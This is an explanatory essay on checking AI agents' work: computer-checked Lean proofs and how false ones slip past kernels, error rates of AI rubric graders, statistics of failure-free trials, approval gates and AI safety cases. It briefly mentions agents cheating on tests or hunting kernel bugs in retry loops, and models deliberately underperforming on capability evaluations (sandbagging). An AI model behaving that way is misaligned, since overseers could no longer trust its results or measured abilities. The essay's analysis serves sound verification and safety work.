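In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the project took 11 days and used about six billion output tokens. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. In the successful run, the agents shared a graph of statements, so one agent could prove a theorem by assuming the statements below it while others proved those. The finished proof has about 13 million lines. Human reviewers took two months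 to find a serious gap in the proof that Andrew Wiles presented in 1993, and Wiles spent a year repairing it.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and usually reviewed each one before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, however, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Approving a false lemma could waste the agents' time, but the lemma couldn't end up in the finished proof, because the kernel would reject any attempt to prove it.

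In October, the AI company Axiom Math completed a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a problem in a published argument for this theorem, which they avoided by using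 a different argument. All these errors had survived publication, so human refereeing also produces false acceptances.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. A person still has to decide whether that statement is the one they meant.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass.

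A mistake that makes a statement false is therefore fairly harmless, but one that produces a true statement different from the intended one is dangerous. Suppose someone handles zero correctly but writes "for some n" instead of "for every n". The checker would then accept a proof for n = 3 alone, which mathematicians have had since the 18th century.

*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an even smaller example, with two lines of code. The first line redefines the plus sign between natural numbers to mean multiplication. The second states and proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is correct because 1 × 0 is 0, but Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". The tools that Rute tried for rechecking proofs and listing their assumptions found nothing wrong. A reader would discover the trick only by looking up what the plus sign means in this file.

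A formal statement is easy to check when it is two lines long. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, whose contents human experts check carefully. Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to no infinite family. In November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considered the existence of Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

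That evidence can reveal some mistakes but not others. If an error had made the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, describe a different group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But if an error made one of the definitions cover groups it shouldn't, the same claim would become easier to prove. Somebody still has to read the definitions to rule this out.

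Fermat's Last Theorem avoids the problem because its statement needs only whole numbers and powers. The proof contains many AI-written definitions, but none appear in the final statement, so mistakes in them can't weaken it. The definitions do limit what else a reader can take from the project. Anthropic's documentation says not to cite its intermediate results as the general classical theorems, because the agents proved only the special cases they needed.

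Sometimes the code omits the main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

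#### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists use a quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had proved that such a theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on November 3 that they were checking whether the formal definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The committee had finished checking this first submission by November 25. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

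The theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. When a definition is too complicated to judge by reading, it is useful for experts to list properties that the intended object must have and require proofs of them.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

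### Extra axioms and faulty kernels

Every Lean proof depends on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most of Mathlib needs only three standard ones. An author can add more, and could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean can therefore print the axioms that any theorem uses.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why readers should check this list. The security company found that Lean had two conflicting ways of extracting part of a text. When the requested part began at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Lean marked the resulting proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct.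 The proof used an extra axiom that treats the compiled code's results as true, so the kernel was not at fault, and the printed list included that axiom.

The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a kernel bug, which the Lean developers fixed an hour after receiving a report that isolated it, according to their *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quoted by skybrian. A malicious program could use the bug to prove anything, according to the release notes for Lean (2026).

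One protection is to run a second, independently written kernel. One such kernel, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both bugs. Lean's later release notes describe another false proof that both kernels accepted, though the developers believe a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it. The lean4lean project also aims to prove mathematically that parts of Lean's kernel are correct, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed one bug.

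The rate of false acceptance is therefore extremely low but not zero. An honest attempt at a proof is unlikely to hit a kernel bug. The risk is greater with an agent that keeps trying anything that might pass, as agents' cheating on other tests suggests, so anyone who runs an agent in a retry loop has more reason to check its proofs with several kernels.

#### Rechecking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

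The platform that Claude's agents used had checked each theorem separately. After it marked the final theorem as proved, one agent advised colleagues not to call the theorem formalized until an independent recheck had finished. Anthropic then took these steps:

1. It recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, outside the platform.
2. It combined them into one project, which fails to build if the final theorem depends on anything beyond the three standard axioms or if any proof is missing.
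3. It derived Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one the agents had proved.
4. It ran a tool named comparator, which confirmed that the proved statement matched a short reference file and sent the whole proof through the kernel again.
5. It ran nanoda, which also accepted everything.

Buzzard tried to compile the code too, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine that size. Ordinary software takes less time and hardware to build, but anyone with such a machine can check the proof this way without reading 13 million lines of code.

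### Four AI graders and 2,464 criteria

Office work has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a computer proof. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert writes for a particular task. An AI grader decides whether the agent's work meets each criterion. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such graders are wrong.

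They used 24 investment-banking tasks of the kind that take a banker about five hours each. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5 had produced the spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. Two practising bankers separately judged every criterion, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. In the final verdicts, the agents met 66.3% of the 2,464 criteria.

The four graders had access to different evidence:

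- AutoRubric reads the record of the agent's actions but can't open the finished files.
- Archipelago gets a list of the files that changed and text extracted from them.
- Agent-as-a-Judge opens the files, following a fixed sequence of steps.
- Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is itself an agent. It works on a copy of the files in the same environment and chooses for each criterion what to open, run or recalculate.

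The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts. The last row comes from a second set of 24 tasks, in which agents acted as personal assistants, for example by sending messages and making bookings.

| What the grader had to check | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated figures | 522 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 19.3 |
| Visual presentation | 406 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 25.0 |
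| Figures copied from a source | 399 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Required sections and files | 322 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| Agreement between files or sheets | 227 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 28.8 |
| Labels and headings | 223 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Disclosures and narrative | 129 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| Dates and sequence | 123 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| Accounting rules | 113 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 23.9 |
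| **All banking criteria** | 2,464 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| **All personal-assistant criteria** | 396 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 7.6 | 19.8 |

The median banking rubric has 104 criteria, so even the best grader makes nine or ten mistakes on a typical piece of work. Dücker and colleagues also report a score that combines how many unmet criteria a grader catches with how many of its rejections are right. This score and the error rates imply that Gandalf accepted about 13% of the unmet banking criteria and rejected about 7% of those the agents had met.

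On the personal-assistant tasks, Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of criteria and Archipelago on 21.8%. The same calculation suggests that nearly all of Archipelago's mistakes were false rejections, and that it rejected about half of the criteria the agents had met. An owner who relied on it would have accepted little bad work but rejected a lot of good work.

#### What the files contain

Extracted text leaves out some evidence. A spreadsheet cell that shows 102.1 might contain a formula or a number that the agent typed in. The two look the same as text, but only the formula will update when someone changes an assumption. A grader that opens the spreadsheet can read the formula and recalculate the result. For a personal assistant, the evidence may not be in a document. Gandalf can query the messaging service to see whether a message went out.

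Access to the files can't be the whole explanation, though. AutoRubric had no files and was still wrong on only 7.6% of the personal-assistant criteria, probably because its record of the agent's actions includes the command that sent each message. A grader needs evidence of the particular thing it has to judge. On banking work, where the finished document matters more, AutoRubric did worst on visual presentation and accounting rules, which a grader can't see in any single action in the record.

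The study compared whole systems that differ in several ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of file access. Dücker and colleagues also removed Gandalf's connection to the environment's special tools, such as a market-data service, and found no measurable loss on the banking tasks. The agents had already saved much of that data in their files, and many criteria state the expected number. Gandalf could open the files in every version of this experiment. The personal-assistant data is unpublished, so outsiders can't reproduce the comparison of 5.3% with 21.8%.

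### The cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini et al.) argues that the ability to verify work is falling behind the ability to do it. If so, the cost of checking increasingly determines how much work people can hand to agents.

The banking tasks fit this view. An agent's attempt cost $0.60 on average. If a banker who earns $100 an hour needs an hour to check the result, a checked report costs $100.60. Making the agent free would reduce this by less than 1%, while halving the review time would cut it almost in half. For Fermat's Last Theorem, most of the work is in producing the proof, which took billions of tokens. Checking it takes some hours on a large computer and a person who can read a one-line statement.

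Less can be confirmed about the work of research agents than about computer-checked proofs or AI-graded reports. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examines 24 systems that carry out some or all of a research project, mainly in AI. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% described any method for checking that a finding was new. Nine systems ran the full research cycle on their own, and only one of those, which predates language-model agents, had an external check on its results built into the cycle. The sample is small and covers only public systems, and the two people who classified them agreed less often about novelty checks than about what developers had released.

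Publishing the seeds and execution records that already exist when a run finishes would save reviewers some of this work, because they would not have to reconstruct the experiment. Experts would still need time to judge whether a finding is new or important.

#### Cheaper graders

AI can also do the checking. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash grades a banking report for about 41 cents, less than it cost to have an agent produce it, and future graders should be more accurate.

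The error rates support part of this reply. Suppose a better agent delivers a report that meets 103 of its 104 criteria. At the rates above, Gandalf would flag about eight criteria, around seven of them wrongly, and a banker could check only those instead of all 104. But 13% of the time, Gandalf would pass the one criterion that the report fails, so the banker would not check it. If half of all reports had such a flaw, between 6% and 7% of all reports would still have it after this review. The true figure could be higher, because Dücker and colleagues measured these rates on work in which a third of the criteria were unmet, and a strong agent's rare mistakes may be harder to spot.

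The owner can reduce the risk by having a person check the hardest criteria. In banking, 26% of the criteria concern visual presentation or agreement between files, but they account for about 44% of Gandalf's errors. A banker who always checked these two kinds would remove nearly half of the errors with about a quarter of the work of a full review.

Newer or more expensive models don't reliably grade better. On the combined score, where 1 is perfect, Gandalf reached 0.895 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, its best result, and 0.883 with the small GPT-5.4-Mini, but only 0.849 with the newer GPT-6.1-Sol. Having Gandalf grade 16 criteria at a time instead of 64 raised its score from 0.858 to 0.880, but grading four at a time lowered it to 0.870 and nearly tripled the cost. Some graders cost far more than the work they assess. The agents produced all 24 reports for $14.36, while grading them once with Archipelago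 and GPT-5.4 cost $144.64. Grading a single report with AutoRubric and GPT-5.4 had cost $189 when the researchers stopped the test.

Human graders still seem to be more accurate. The two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria, and one of them must have been wrong each time. Each was therefore wrong on about 4% on average, or slightly more if they sometimes made the same mistake. That is less than half of Gandalf's error rate, although the comparison favours the bankers because their judgments helped to determine the right answers.

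Even a perfect grader needs a rubric, and an expert had to write between 67 and 128 criteria for each banking task. The grader will still pass a report with a fault that none of the criteria cover. Mathematicians have the same problem with formal statements, but they need to state a theorem only once, whereas a bank needs at least some new criteria for each new deal.

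## How much testing supports a claim about unattended work

An owner who stops checking each of an agent's outputs has to rely on a claim about all of them, such as "this agent gets fewer than one task in a thousand wrong". Tests can support such a claim, but showing a lower failure rate takes many more tests, and the results apply only while the agent and its work stay the same.

### Four dimensions of reliability

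Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They measured them with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1. The table gives the main metrics.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | How closely the runs agreed in outcome, actions and resources used |
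| Robustness | Reworded requests, made tools fail 20% of the time, or changed data formats and tool names | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was of success | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o search the transcripts for broken rules | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations |

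The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

The formula for consistent outcomes comes from the variance. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is largest (1/4) when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

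1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The formula treats success and failure alike, so a task that always fails scores (0 − 1)² = 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.64. If a better model turns a hopeless task into one that succeeds half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0. Some models in the study were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

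The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves web browsing and files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their success rate. Their outcomes were still inconsistent, and some models did much worse when only the wording of the request changed.

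The quirk in the consistency formula can explain only a little of this lag, because outcome consistency makes up one ninth of the overall score. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability follows from capability only at the limit, where a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, and that current agents are far from that limit.

If an agent were less confident about the runs it got wrong, an owner who wants to review less could check only the low-confidence runs. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failed runs. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better, and 26 tasks are too few to measure by how much.

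### Identical runs and longer tasks

A single benchmark run is a poor basis for comparing similar agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model at two randomness settings and ran every configuration ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The largest gap came from Devstral-2, which solved between 60.6% and 66.6% of the problems even with its randomness set to zero.

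That setting doesn't make runs identical, because rounding and the grouping of requests on the server still vary. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the run with the wider search solved the problem.

With the typical spread in this study, a developer needs about nine full runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. Repeating the same 500 problems still doesn't show how the agent would do on different ones.

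One way other problems can differ is by taking longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. They ran each model on each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. The table shows averages across the models in a ReAct scaffold, with partial credit scored from 0 to 1.

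| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Performance on document work hardly declined as tasks got longer, partly because some tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls. Results on short tasks were also a poor guide to which model would do better on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B each succeeded on about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 34.3% and Llama on 54.5%.

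As tasks got longer, some models' success rates fell faster than they would if every step had the same independent risk of failure. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to errors that lead to more errors within a run. That can't be the whole explanation, because concentrating the same number of errors in fewer runs would leave more runs without any. The longer tasks probably also had harder steps.

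### The number of failure-free trials

None of these scores measures how often the agent will fail at an owner's own work. The simplest way to find out is to give the agent n tasks drawn at random from that work and check every result.

Suppose the agent gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. An owner who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit needs enough trials that an agent exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

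(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p. The last two columns of the table show what an agent exactly at the limit would do with 4,000 tasks a month.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Expected failures in a month | Chance of a month without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 40 | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.4 | 67% |

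An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks has less than a 2% chance of getting through a month of 4,000 tasks without a failure (0.999^4,000). To show with 95% confidence that an agent has at least a 95% chance of completing such a month without a failure, its owner would need about 234,000 failure-free trials, or nearly five years of the agent's normal work.

The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would rarely pass the test. The probability that an agent that passed is below the limit also depends on how good agents of its kind usually are, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

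Good agents can fail this test. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has one-tenth the failure rate that a 0.1% limit allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. An owner can instead plan a test that allows one failure, which takes 473 trials rather than 299 for a limit of 1%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayes' rule to ask how long a clean record is likely to last. They started from almost complete ignorance about the failure rate. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t is then

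t₀ / (t₀ + t)

One clean month therefore gives only even odds that the next will be clean, and the owner would need 19 clean months to reach 95%. The earlier calculation gives five years because it uses the highest failure rate that the test hasn't ruled out, while this formula averages over all possible rates.

### What breaks the calculation

The number of trials means little if the trials aren't independent. Suppose an owner runs 3,000 trials by giving an agent 150 tasks 20 times each. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeats add no information, and a record with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 2%, not 0.1%.

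Failures can also come in groups, for example when a website changes its layout and an agent misreads every page until someone notices. If an agent fails 0.1% of tasks on average, but in groups of ten, it has about a 74% chance of passing a test of 2,995 consecutive tasks, compared with 5% if its failures were independent.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, found that some companies' failures were unevenly spread in California's records of self-driving tests, which list each time a car left autonomous mode. The variance of the monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, but close to the expected level for two other companies. After allowing for the extra variance, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change.

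The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones. If the test left out a kind of task that makes up 2% of real work, and the agent fails at one in ten of those tasks, they add 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, twice the limit that 2,995 trials without a failure seemed to support. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it, so there is no fixed set of tasks to sample from. Tasks can also be left out by accident. In a trial run by Khanal and colleagues, three models used up their free quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated measured success by up to 15%.

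Earlier trials are also much weaker evidence once the model or scaffold changes, even if the change is meant to help. When Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for their own observations, six of the ten models did worse on the longer tasks and none improved noticeably. If an agent does 4,000 tasks a month and gets a new model every month, each version has a record of at most 4,000 tasks. Even a month without failures then supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.075%.

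Hidden retries can make an agent look far more reliable than it is. Suppose the test software repeats a failed run up to two more times, but the deployed system doesn't. An agent that fails independently 10% of the time will appear to fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). The retry loop in τ-bench's software similarly inflated the scores of weak models. Developers can also retry the entire test. If they try ten versions of a prompt, each on 299 new tasks, and every version fails 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will pass every task.

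A clean record covers only failures that the check can detect. If the check catches a share d of failures, the trials limit d × p, so the limit on the failure rate p is 1/d times as high as it would be with a perfect check. If the check misses half of all failures, 299 clean trials support a limit of about 2% instead of 1%, and the owner needs 598 to support 1%. If it misses nine in ten, 299 clean trials support a limit of only about 10%. No number of clean trials can limit the rate of a kind of failure that the check never catches.

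Extra trials can make up for a check's miss rate if that rate is known, but owners seldom know it because the missed failures don't appear in the check's records. They can estimate it by having a person examine a random sample of accepted outputs, provided the person can recognise the failures.

### When the limit has to be extremely low

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Critical systems on civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

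In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

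Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli used failure rates that other researchers had recorded while removing bugs from six programs, and extended the trends to the required level. They estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The most frequent faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing in total.

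Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Trials of many agents could also run quickly, because an owner can run thousands of copies at once. Checking the results is harder to speed up. At the banking example's costs of $0.60 per attempt and $100 per check, 30,000 trials would cost $18,000 to run and $3 million to check.

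*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same shift in ordinary software. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt had become whether the test software and the procedure for judging results could be trusted.

Most work people now give to agents doesn't require a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion. A few hundred well-chosen trials can support a claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, which may be enough for sorting documents or drafting replies. The old results matter for an agent that can move large sums, change medical records or shut down equipment, especially if it acts thousands of times a day.

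### Other evidence, experience and limits on harm

Besides test results, a developer may point out that its earlier agents all met the same requirement. Littlewood and Strigini put a number on this argument. If n out of n earlier products succeeded, and nothing else is known about the developer's success rate, the chance that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, so the new agent still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this is generous, because the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining a good history with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

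For some work, a proof can support a claim better than testing can. If a checker as strong as Lean's kernel accepts a proof of the right formal statement, the owner hardly needs to know how often the agent fails. For software, the real environment may still differ from the one the proof assumes, as Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993.

Operating experience comes from real tasks, which removes much of the doubt about whether the trials are representative. The US Bell telephone network reportedly kept its switches' downtime to three minutes a year, which its operators could confirm only by running many switches for a long time. But a large outage in January 1990 ended that record.

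An owner can gain experience more safely by having people review every output at first. At 4,000 tasks a month, an agent could complete 2,995 reviewed tasks in about three weeks, and the reviewers would catch most failures before they did harm. These tasks count as trials only if the reviewers check them properly and record the agent's uncorrected output. Littlewood and Strigini mention another option, setting a less strict requirement early in a system's life. They add that this is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and people shouldn't present it as a technical finding.

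The owner can also limit the harm a failure can do. Pan and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and sending every action with outside effects through a separate gate that the agent can't change. If the agent attempts a harmful action in at most 0.1% of tasks, and the gate lets through at most 1% of those attempts, no more than one task in 100,000 ends in harm. Testing the whole system directly for that rate would take about 300,000 trials without harm. Testing the two parts separately takes 2,995 trials in which the agent attempts nothing harmful and 299 harmful actions that the gate blocks, although confidence in the combined result falls to about 90%.

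This shortcut works only if the harmful actions used to test the gate resemble those the agent would attempt. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job, and the programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. A gate that relies on a second AI model may likewise share the agent's mistakes, so the best test cases are again the agent's own errors. A good agent makes few errors, so it is worth the owner keeping every one.

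A gate's effect is easier to predict when its rule is simple. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if a system has few interacting parts and those parts fail together in simple ways. A fixed spending limit meets this condition far better than a second agent does. If an agent can refund at most $50 at a time, four wrong refunds a month cost no more than $200. But if the tests were misleading and the agent gets one refund in ten wrong, 400 wrong refunds a month could cost $20,000. A monthly limit of $1,000 on all refunds would cap the loss at that amount, whatever the failure rate.

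## Building the difference into a safety case

An owner who has test results, an approval gate and a spending limit still has to show that together they make unattended work safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that does this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) traces the method to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car making. Leading AI developers now mention it in their safety policies. Arguing that a model can't do harm requires different numbers from arguing that an agent can work alone, even if both arguments start from the same test runs.

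### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A *claim* is a statement about the system, for example that it can't help an amateur break into a power company's network. *Evidence*, such as a test result, supports the claim. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the *assumptions* are whatever else must be true for that reasoning to hold, for example that the test tasks resemble real attacks. In the Django case, the faulty assumption was that the test would catch a flush() that did nothing.

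Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose six steps for AI. Developers describe the whole system and where it will run, list the outcomes it must not cause, and justify their assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. They then divide the system into parts, assess how each part could cause one of those outcomes alone, and finally assess how the parts could cause one together. The arguments in these steps can be of four kinds:

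- *inability*: the AI could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions;
- *control*: it could not cause the harm under the restrictions that the developer has put in place;
- *trustworthiness*: it could cause the harm, but it consistently behaves as intended;
- *deference*: credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

Clymer and colleagues compare these to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant, be in jail or just not steal, or the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on arguments further down the list as AI becomes more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early cases will rely on inability and later ones mostly won't, because models will eventually have dangerous capabilities.

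The case for letting an agent work unattended rests mainly on its trustworthiness. A coding agent can merge a bad change, but its owner argues that it rarely does. Restricting what the agent can access adds a control argument. Pan and colleagues call a written argument of this type a "reliability case". It needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence that expires when the model or its tools change.

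### An inability argument, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the danger of cyberattacks. The argument goes from a general claim to specific test results.

1. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues give no numerical limit because they think nobody can yet measure this risk reliably.
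2. The developer separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Nobody can write tests for unknown attacks, so the developer monitors for them after release. It also needs one procedure for revising the case and another for taking the model offline quickly.
3. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest combinations first, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
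4. The developer chooses *proxy tasks*, which are safe tests that stand in for a real attack. Here they are two sets of security puzzles, one about finding weaknesses and one about exploiting them. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. Experiments or expert estimates have to establish how each tier scores without the model.
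5. The developer decides how to run the tests. The model can work as an agent on its own, work with hints from a person, or help volunteers who do the tasks themselves.
6. The scores have to stay below the threshold, and an independent reviewer looks for mistakes. The developer also has to show that the testers brought out the model's full ability. They might have made too little effort, or the model might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

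To account for the most capable attackers, step 6 requires testers to give the model tools and scaffolds, fine-tune it on examples, and continue until further work brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. For example, developers have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly, and attackers may keep better scaffolds or training data secret. Setting the threshold well below a dangerous level partly addresses these problems. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin by also testing easier versions of the task. They consider the margin necessary because testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold for any given task.

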